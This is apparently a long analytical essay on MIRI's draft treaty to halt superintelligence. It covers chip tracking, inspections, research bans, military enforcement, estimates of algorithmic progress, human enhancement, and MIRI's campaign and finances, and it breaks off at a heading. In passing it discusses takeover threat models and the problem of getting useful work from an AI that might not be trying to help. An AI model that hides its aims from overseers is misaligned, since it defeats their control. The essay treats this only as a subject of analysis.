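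An appendix to the report has a slower timetable. Authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of a thousand by day 10, clusters of a hundred by day 100, and clusters of sixteen in the second year. This makes sense because smaller clusters train models more slowly. A hundred chips need 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and sixteen need two years, so the authorities would find most clusters shortly before they could exceed the main limit. But the timetable conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty, and it would give some small clusters enough time to exceed the limit on post-training.

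Scher and colleagues are confident that governments could find data centres with more than 10,000 chips, because satellites can detect their big buildings, power lines and waste heat. They are unsure about sites with a thousand chips and think finding fewer than a hundred chips could be quite difficult. To find these smaller sites, governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians, tips from whistleblowers and payments to owners who came forward.

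New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Monitors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The authors acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, which would need separate monitoring.

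They also consider the objection that tracking old chips is a waste of effort, since new ones will soon outnumber them. They reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If a country needs 100,000 chips for a secret project, it doesn't matter that the rest of the world has bought ten million new ones. Asking owners to volunteer would not be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. The authors think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for the two-month frontier run described above, if someone could gather them in one place unnoticed.

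### Checking what the chips do

People would still be allowed to run existing models on the monitored chips, so inspectors would have to tell running a model from training one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the chips can still answer users' questions but can't easily train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

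Much of this would need people on site at first, because a government could probably get around the security features of current chips. The authors think secure remote monitoring might take two to five more years to develop. They would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, where they expect the strongest resistance. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for militaries, so this is a large concession. The limits would still apply to the military, but foreign inspectors might see much less of its activity.

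A stricter treaty would require governments to destroy the chips. If they also closed the chip factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The authors want to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and because they think monitoring can work, but keeping them means that a cheating government would have to be caught much sooner.

Suppose the coalition has a probability q of noticing a secret project in any given year, and the project takes t years. The chance that it finishes unnoticed is

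(1 − q)^t.

If q is 50%, a two-month project has an 89% chance of finishing unnoticed, a two-year project 25%, and a ten-year project 0.1%. A data centre with resident inspectors should have a far higher q, or the treaty would be worthless. But the calculation shows how heavily the draft relies on inspectors because it leaves the chips in existence.

Even with all these checks, the authors worry about secret projects. They expect large projects to leak because these need many researchers, technicians and suppliers, some of whom may fear superintelligence themselves. The treaty would cancel any contract that stopped such people from speaking and would offer them and their families asylum. Small projects that used ordinary computers and a different approach to AI would be harder to detect. The authors say it is hard to predict how well their measures would work, and that world leaders might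 someday have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty.

### Restricting research

In the TIME article, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the cap on computation as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues keep that option but mainly want to stop people from finding better algorithms. Otherwise, they argue, the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and would be wrong even if it worked.

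The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training across many scattered sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work.

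To check that a country was complying, American and Chinese officials could interview its AI researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The authors think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are critical to frontier work. Watching everyone in the field would be a much larger undertaking, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did from 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists from selling their skills.

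Many readers will object to the treaty's restrictions on research even if they accept the rest. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they don't think the limits on computation would last without it. They say in their announcement that they hope fields outside AI would hardly notice the rules. Drug discovery, medical diagnosis and other specialised uses of AI would remain legal.

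These uses may be harder to separate from general AI than this suggests. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came out of work on machine translation. Under the draft treaty, a government might have to suppress a discovery made during legal research, and each country would have to set up a secure way to report such accidents.

The main American precedent for banning ideas is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. Whether this violates the right to free speech is still unresolved. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the courts settled the question. The United States also restricted encryption as a military technology until 1996. These examples show that a democracy can try to control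 knowledge, but this would probably be harder with AI, because thousands of people already know the methods and universities teach them openly.

### What would happen to existing AI

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, including chatbots that companies run from monitored data centres. By mid-2025, developers had trained between fifty and a hundred models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. The authors don't think governments could recall the released models, so the treaty would limit further training instead. Its technical body could approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

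Letting existing models keep running is much more permissive than closing all the large clusters, but it is safe only if those models are safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that using such models could bring superintelligence much closer. AI has advanced a great deal since then. If the models in use when the treaty began could do much of the work of AI researchers, a ban on training would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to check what people asked the models to do, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive and might become impossible.

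People could also get better results from an old model without retraining it, for instance by giving it better instructions. The draft does not ban this, though the technical body would test models regularly and could recommend tighter limits.

### Countries that refuse to join

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or the machines for making them to non-members, though companies in non-member countries might still rent monitored chips over the internet. The coalition could also cut off those rentals and impose sanctions and visa bans. Countries would have an incentive to join, since only members would have an accepted right to own large numbers of AI chips. The authors expect nearly every country to join if the United States and China lead, because few are in a position to defy both.

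A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The authors acknowledge that such rules may fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The authors suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either government permanently disable the other's chips, but they leave this out of the draft.

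### The use of force

If pressure failed and there was credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to try peaceful means first unless time was short, minimise harm to civilians, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The target could be a member, a non-member or a country that had left.

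The authors say other treaties often leave such threats unstated. They include theirs because deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because written rules may prevent governments from using AI as an excuse for other wars. They also think states that understood the danger would attack whether or not a treaty allowed it.

Their examples include the computer virus, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In each case, stronger countries attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons, so the examples are little evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China. The promise not to retaliate would also offer little protection, because a government secretly building superintelligence would already be breaking the treaty,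 and a non-member would never have made the promise.

Whether such an attack could be justified depends mostly on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose bombing it has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the data centre has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the attack is clearly the smaller risk. If that chance is 0.5%, the attack is much harder to defend, even for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that extinction would be worse than nuclear war. Officials would have to make this judgement quickly, with incomplete intelligence, about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Even if a treaty required credible evidence, governments could still disagree about what the evidence means.

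### Surveillance and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track all chips, monitor their use and keep files on researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it, and they could then rule permanently. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and controls exports. Narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries could reduce the danger of abuse.

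The first of these answers works best on people who reject MIRI's view of alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy has more reason to fear a permanent dictatorship, and so may find the answer persuasive. If MIRI is right that nobody can make a superintelligence do what its builders want, then no small group will use one to rule the world, and the alternative to the treaty is extinction. That would be a different and even stronger reason to accept some surveillance.

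It is also unclear how well joint control would protect people within each country. American and Chinese officials would have good reasons to report each other's hidden chips, but much less reason to object if the other government used its list of researchers to harass critics. The draft treaty protects people who report violations, and it sets rules for keeping secrets, but ordinary citizens would have to rely mostly on their own country's laws for protection.

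### Whether the United States and China would want it

Under the treaty, the United States would lose its lead in AI and let a Chinese official veto American training runs. China would lose its chance to catch up, accept American inspectors, and need American consent to import more equipment for making AI chips. The authors acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree.

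MIRI argues that governments should not need to be certain of extinction before acting, because even a 10% chance is far above the risks they tolerate elsewhere. Nuclear regulators, for instance, take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

But not everyone accepts 10%. A commenter who discussed the TIME article put the risk at about 1% and said they would openly oppose the policy unless supporters offered much more money for research on extending life and increasing intelligence. Another commenter replied that 1% of eight billion people is still eighty million. This is a good answer if the choice is between everyone stopping and everyone continuing. But a president who expects the other side to cheat might lose the race by stopping and still face most of the risk. The inspections are therefore as important for persuading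 a government to join as for catching it if it cheats later.

The incentives for a halt are usually compared with those behind treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that this comparison has shortcomings and that a defensive military coalition is also a key model. Former rivals and even enemies have joined forces against an urgent common threat. On this view, the United States and China would not need to trust or like each other. They would cooperate because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them both.

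The comparison explains why enemies might cooperate and why the draft includes military action. But the United States and the Soviet Union became allies in 1941 after Germany invaded one of them, when everyone could see its armies. A superintelligence does not exist yet, and the people most likely to build one work for companies that both governments regard as national assets. Leaders would have to accept that their own best companies were part of the threat before the coalition made sense to them.

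Scher and colleagues believe their plan "would be technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, but they say the political will to do so does not exist. The two claims are independent. Someone might think that governments could be persuaded but that small secret projects would escape inspection, or that the inspections would work but no president would ever sign.

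The authors also warn that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective, since a dangerous model might need fewer chips or might already exist when the treaty began. In the conference version, published eight months after the report, Scher and colleagues repeat that the plan would be sufficient "if implemented today". By their own reasoning, this claim becomes harder to defend with each new generation of models, and they offer no new evidence in that version that it is still true.

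MIRI says many policies look impossible until shortly before governments adopt them, and that a crisis, a near miss or a wave of public support might quickly build political will for a halt. It does not expect states to sign the whole treaty at once. The United States and China might begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, counting the chips in their own countries and paying for research on inspections. Later they could set up secure lines between their officials, warn each other about large training runs and test the inspections together before agreeing to any limits. Most of these steps would be useful even to governments that never intended to halt AI, and the steps would also give governments much of the off switch that MIRI asked for in 2024.

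## How long a halt must last and how it could end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. In the January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that a halt should continue until humanity's understanding of smarter-than-human AI, and its justified confidence in that understanding, had "drastically changed". Before it ended, developers would also need to be able to keep such systems away from malicious or careless people. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher wrote that reaching this level of assurance could take decades of dedicated research.

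### Knowing when to stop waiting

The November 2025 report comes closer to a test for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls prevented misuse and theft. One internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, or might be too short. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last decades but that leaders can end early.

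Officials would find these conditions hard to apply, and Bourgon concedes in the update that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to move forward. The researchers' record would consist of successes with systems too weak to take over, which MIRI considers poor evidence about stronger ones. By MIRI's own reasoning, then, officials would have to rely mostly on agreement among experts, who could all be wrong. The United States and China would also both have to accept the experts' verdict, because the treaty's council needs consensus to raise a limit. If only one government were convinced, it could wait or leave the treaty.

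### Making people smarter first

To get around much of this, Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on human cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation, which means copying people's minds into software. He and Yudkowsky would leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Bourgon's update says this route is far less risky and has much clearer criteria for success. For example, an official could check whether treated volunteers solve harder problems than before, or whether an emulated person remembers their childhood.

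The plan also requires an official of ordinary intelligence to decide whether to believe the enhanced researchers when they say they can build a safe superintelligence. Their record on other hard problems and the fact that they are human would help, but the official could not check their claim.

Soares and Yudkowsky give a longer argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that people are not yet smart enough to be trusted when they think they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept thinking they had learned to make gold. Most sciences survive such mistakes because scientists can try again. Soares and Yudkowsky hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they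 were fooling themselves, and would stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't.

They expect that many enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the plan could not win a race that ends in 2028 or 2032, and the halt has to come first. They call success very uncertain and want governments to explore other routes too. They say readers who dislike enhancement can still support the halt. According to Bourgon's update, people at MIRI differ in how hopeful they are about Soares's proposal.

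*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives a shorter argument for human intelligence amplification (HIA), using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. But it would also help the people who build AI, as Byrnes objected to Dai, so the argument is much stronger if a halt is already restraining them.

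### What enhancement can do now

Very little of this exists. Soares and Yudkowsky say they are not experts in the biology, and in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* they ask scientists, funders and regulators to contact them. They write that plenty of research is relevant but few people discuss the technical challenge directly. Of the ten works they list, seven concern inherited genes. One of these, a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues on editing many genes at once, deals with disease. Only two concern adults. One argues gene editing might significantly raise an adult's intelligence, and the other speculates about connecting brains to computers. None of the ten is about brain emulation.

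Existing methods for making people smarter are much weaker. One contributor to *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* mentions embryo selection and iodised salt, which helps children who would otherwise get too little iodine, but prefers to work on adults because AI seems likely to arrive before a new generation could grow up. A commenter on Bourgon's update thought that nobody was close to imaging a brain in enough detail to emulate it, and that breeding much smarter people through repeated embryo selection might take a century or two.

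A halt would remove the race, but it would have to be long. Suppose scientists need ten years to develop a safe way of editing embryos, the first children need twenty-five to grow up and train, and they then work on alignment for fifteen. Governments would then have to keep the halt in place for fifty years. A treatment for adults would cut this to twenty-five years, which is a strong reason to prefer one if it is possible.

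Another commenter on the update concluded that if a halt is likely to be short or fragile, scientists should start building the field now so that they are ready to use the time when it comes.

### Whether enhanced people would be safe

A reader commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says the hard part of alignment is raising a mind's intelligence while keeping its values the same, and that this is just as hard with a human mind. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution. They admit that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

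This answer works fairly well for someone a little cleverer than Einstein, but less well for emulated people, who could run much faster than a living brain and copy themselves. One commenter on the update thought that even the nicest human might destroy everyone by accident after millions of years of subjective time with superhuman abilities. Another suggested emulating many people with different values and enhancing them gradually, so that none got far ahead. Someone would have to enforce that too, perhaps against people cleverer than the enforcers. Modest biological enhancement is safer, but it may mean waiting a generation for the enhanced people to grow up.

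### Whether ordinary alignment research would be a better use of the time

Scher and colleagues assume that governments would pay for more alignment research, since the conditions they propose for ending the halt depend on it. Governments could also pay for human enhancement. Soares and Yudkowsky differ from other researchers mainly in how much they expect from people without enhancement.

AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. OpenAI created its Superalignment team for this purpose but has since disbanded it, while Anthropic is still pursuing the approach. Scher and colleagues accept that it might work if developers were far more careful than they are today. But early AGIs may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous. People would also need to know that the AI was trying to help, or else get useful work out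 of one that wasn't. Enhanced humans have an advantage here, because they would presumably want humanity to survive. Someone who trusts testing more than MIRI does would give this advantage less weight, and might see little reason to wait for human enhancement.

### How better algorithms wear down the limit

A halt of several decades also has to survive progress in algorithms, which wears down any fixed limit on computation. Let C be the largest run the treaty allows and F the largest run before the halt. Let g be the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability each year. After t years, a run at the limit achieves what a run of C × g^t would have achieved at the start. It matches the old frontier when C × g^t = F, or

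t = ln(F/C) / ln(g).

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The treaty's limit for new models is 10^24 FLOP, so F/C is 500. Estimating g is harder.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The paper uses more than 200 results, covering 2012 to 2023, from two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. It fits equations to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. Halving every eight months means that the computation needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 3, each year, the figure that Scher and colleagues use in their report.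 This figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

Ho and other colleagues used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined many tests into one capability score, and assumed that

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family had a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives g = exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But they had only four models in each family. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a g of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

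In December 2025, Scher published a simpler analysis, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several levels on an index that averages ten tests, he found the models that had successively reached that level with less computation and drew a line through them. The median line gives a g of 16, and an average with his own weights gives about 60. After considering other evidence, his best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

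Some of Scher's trend lines rest on two or three models, and one implies an improvement of about 30,000 times a year. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called the method unreliable for this reason. The critic also said that developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, and that newer models do more computation when they answer a question, which training figures leave out. Still, the critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for this kind of progress and made a forecast similar to Scher's. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a twentyfold fall in the computation needed to reach a particular score, and the critic predicted about thirteenfold.

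The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Scher includes them because he is measuring catch-up, or how fast models trained with less compute reach abilities that a model trained with more compute already has. Progress at the frontier may be slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

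| Estimate of g | Basis | Years until a run at the limit matches the old frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 5.7 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 2.2 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.5 |

The choice of F matters much less. If some company had secretly done a training run ten times larger than Grok 4's, the answer at g = 10 would rise by one year.

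The table estimates when legal training runs would catch up with the old frontier, not when they would reach superintelligence. The treaty lets people keep using existing models, so a new model that only equals them adds little danger. The danger grows afterwards, as each year of progress takes legal runs further past that frontier. Progress might also slow down at that point. Until then, developers can train on the outputs of the older, larger models, but distillation can't give a model abilities that no model has reached. The catch-up rate is therefore right for the table, but later progress should be estimated with the slower frontier rate.

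A cap on computation might by itself slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's account of their experiments, the advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, which the treaty would forbid. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey by a University of Chicago team, which also found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and test. But Gundlach's team ran no experiments above about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and people might keep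 improving data without large runs.

### Lowering the limit and restricting research

To hold abilities constant by lowering the limit alone, governments would have to divide it by g every year. Even at g = 3, the limit would fall from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years, an amount of computation that a single H100 can do in about twelve hours. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would shrink from sixteen chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, so governments would soon be inspecting personal computers. Lowering the limits can therefore prolong a halt by a few years, but not by several decades.

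The treaty relies on its research ban for the rest, and the formula shows how effective the ban must be. For a limit to last t years, g can be no larger than (F/C)^(1/t). If the halt must last thirty years, Yudkowsky's rough 2023 figure for alignment, the maximum is 500^(1/30), or 1.23. Methods could then improve by at most 23% a year, compared with the tenfold improvement that Epoch AI estimates now. For the fifty-year enhancement plan, the maximum is 13%. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten during a thirty-year halt would raise the maximum only to 33%.

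This standard is demanding but not absurd, because the ban would remove the salaries, large experiments and open publication that drive much of the present progress. A single discovery is a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If progress were otherwise 23% a year, one such discovery would use up nine and a half years of the halt. The treaty's technical director could lower the limit as soon as they learned of the discovery, but a government that made it in secret would have a strong reason to hide it. Scher and colleagues also warn that a different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

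### If the halt breaks down

Anyone who left or broke the treaty could start ahead of where the frontier stood when the halt began. Suppose a halt lasts ten years, methods improve by 23% a year, and the number of monitored chips grows by 30% a year. Methods would then be eight times better and there would be fourteen times as many chips, so a developer with the same share of the world's chips could use about 110 times as much effective computation as before the halt. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. With methods also improving tenfold a year, effective computation now grows by a factor of 50 a year, so a 110-fold increase equals only about fourteen months of progress at the current rate.

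The result is worse if the research ban has been failing unnoticed. At g = 3, ten years of better methods and extra chips give a factor of about 800,000, equal to three and a half years of ordinary progress. That is less than the world would have had without a halt, but it could all arrive in one training run, with no intermediate systems for people to study first. Several rivals might also be racing to do that run.

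AI that can do AI research could enlarge the jump. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. If the loop is strong enough, very dangerous abilities could appear suddenly even without more chips. Epoch AI's review finds this less likely than some earlier work did, because large advances seem to need large runs, but does not rule it out.

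Governments could make the jump smaller by stopping chip production or destroying chips, though Scher and colleagues decided against both. If the halt ended by agreement, governments could instead raise the limit gradually inside the one monitored project. The jump is therefore mainly a danger if the halt collapses. It is a reason not to start a halt only if collapse is likely and the years gained beforehand would be of little use.

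### The cost of waiting

MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's podcast, that a superintelligence people could control might bring abundance and flourishing on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. But a halt with no end date and no clear test for ending it could last forever, and MIRI accepts that risk because it expects the alternative to be extinction. Some of its supporters would not mind a permanent halt; one commenter on the update said the right time to resume was between a hundred years away and never, and probably closer to never.

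Others pointed out that much medical and scientific progress would continue without AGI. Soares and Yudkowsky think enhanced people could add to that progress, which would weaken the case for rushing to build AGI.

Even a halt that ends on time could lead to many deaths that an aligned superintelligence would have prevented. About sixty million people die each year, so around 1.8 billion would die during a thirty-year halt. If we assume, very generously, that the superintelligence would have saved all of them, and count only the eight billion people alive now, we can estimate how much a halt must improve humanity's chance of survival. If that chance is p without a halt, the halt has to raise it by about 0.29 × p to save more lives than are lost by waiting. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% needs an improvement of only three percentage points, while someone who thinks it is 90% needs twenty-six,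 which is impossible because the chance can rise by only ten. Counting future generations would strongly favour waiting, since extinction would prevent them from living. But a person who gives most weight to people alive today, and who puts the risk at 10%, could reasonably support a pause of a few years and oppose one of thirty.

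## MIRI's campaign and how governments have responded

In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager published a strategy for persuading the major powers to order a halt to frontier AI development.

### How persuasion was supposed to work

MIRI's plan was to argue bluntly in public that building superintelligence would get everyone killed. As more people discussed this, politicians would be able to propose a worldwide shutdown without looking ridiculous. Officials and their advisers would examine the argument, come to believe it, pass strong laws and negotiate with other powers. MIRI wrote that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, the range of policies that people take seriously, rather than shift it.

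MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It thought some of them could not judge its claims, so it also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, especially those with experience in national security. It wanted to reach the public because elected officials like to please voters. It kept talking to technical readers because they were its most committed supporters and would hold it to a high standard. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to.

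People had advised the communications manager to be more diplomatic. The manager replied that many other groups were already doing that, and that staff at those groups often agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. The manager added that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. MIRI also thought that only the full argument could motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wanted. It feared that officials who had heard a milder version would bargain the policy down, as they do with most bills, until it no longer protected anyone. MIRI accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

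MIRI also decided to leave organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. It wanted to find spokespeople other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were stretched, and by 2026 Soares and Bourgon were making many of the public appearances. MIRI's position on protests has shifted a little. In its June 2026 newsletter, it gave supporters the details of a march in San Francisco and urged them to ask their representatives to support a halt.

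The strategy depends on the strong claim that officials will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Both parts of this claim are doubtful. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building, so people can accept that the danger is real without stopping. And a government might agree to count chips or accept inspectors because it distrusts a rival, without believing anything MIRI says about alignment. The doubt about whether understanding leads to action matters more, because the whole campaign aims to produce understanding.

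### Money and staff

The change in strategy is easy to see in MIRI's spending. The figures below come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and general | $1.45 million | $2.01 million |
| Fundraising | $0.02 million | $0.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

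Research fell from half of all spending to less than a quarter, and outreach rose from about a quarter to half. MIRI spent $250 on advertising in 2024 and about $350,000 in 2025, presumably most of it on launching the book. The accounts put all research under one heading, so a reader can't tell how much of the $1.76 million went to alignment and how much to technical governance. (A note in the same accounts, perhaps left over from earlier years, still describes its work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".)

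When MIRI changed course, it did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund publicity. In December 2025, it held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. About 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time, but returning donors provided 62% of the money from individuals.

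Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The gifts and the $12.4 million in net assets that auditors recorded at the end of 2025 add up to about $25 million. That is enough for MIRI to continue the campaign for a little over three years at its 2025 rate of spending, though it is a small sum for OpenAI or Google.

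A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could move to policy work, which might need quite different skills. MIRI has mostly dealt with this by hiring other people. In December 2025, *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduced a new staff member who had been the Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council. The communications team then had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky. In a notice recruiting more, MIRI promised "ambitious experimentation" in 2026.

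### Work with officials

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so it may not campaign for or against candidates and can do only limited lobbying for particular laws. It can freely explain a danger to officials and publish research on what governments could do about it.

Bourgon, Soares and the Technical Governance Team do most of this work. The team took part in the working groups that wrote the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. Scher spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, and Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. In spring 2026, the team had six papers accepted for a workshop on technical governance at a large machine-learning conference.

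MIRI says several members of Congress told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, though they may just have been polite. Senator Bernie Sanders, who agrees with MIRI about the danger, gave a bleaker account at an online forum he held in April 2026 on AI and the need for international cooperation. According to MIRI, he said he could state unequivocally that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

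### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 to put MIRI's case to general readers. It became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI noted that the New Yorker had listed it among the year's best books so far. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. They also mention praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio.

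Some reviewers were much less impressed. Clara Collier, writing in Asterisk magazine, thought the book was less coherent than the authors' earlier work. She mainly objected that Yudkowsky's conclusions had not changed since 2008, though modern AI is completely different from the hand-coded systems he had in mind then. She argued that systems trained on human writing might absorb human values, which would count against him. A MIRI employee replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the type of system had never been crucial, and that what mattered was how capable it was and whether anyone could specify its goals. The employee thought that training a system, rather than writing it by hand, made its goals harder to specify.

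The reply explains why Yudkowsky did not have to rebuild his argument when the technology changed. But it also makes the argument harder to test, because evidence about one kind of AI does little to support or weaken an argument about every possible kind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in the title of their critique of the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

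### What people think about extinction

It is hard to tell how many minds the book or the rest of the campaign has changed. In 2024 MIRI wrote that it could not easily measure which channels worked, and at the end of 2025 it was still hoping to hire someone to measure this. It has mentioned one measurement, a survey of people's views on extinction before and after a talk that Soares gave at Harvard. MIRI wrote that the survey showed the talk "made waves", but gave no figures. Even a large effect would be weak evidence about the public, since people who attend a talk about a book are already interested, and nobody has shown that any change in their views lasted.

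The available research on the wider public is discouraging for MIRI's campaign. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported findings from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety. People ranked existential risk last among their possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. A ranking does not show how strongly people feel, so fear of extinction could have grown and still ranked last. Still, politicians who want votes have more reason to talk about jobs than about extinction.

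MIRI has adjusted to this by also covering jobs, robots and privacy in AI StopWatch, the daily news service it announced in June 2026. It hopes that readers who come for these subjects will be more willing to consider its views on extinction. This approach is milder than the 2024 strategy, though the writers still give their honest opinions.

### Whether bluntness puts officials off

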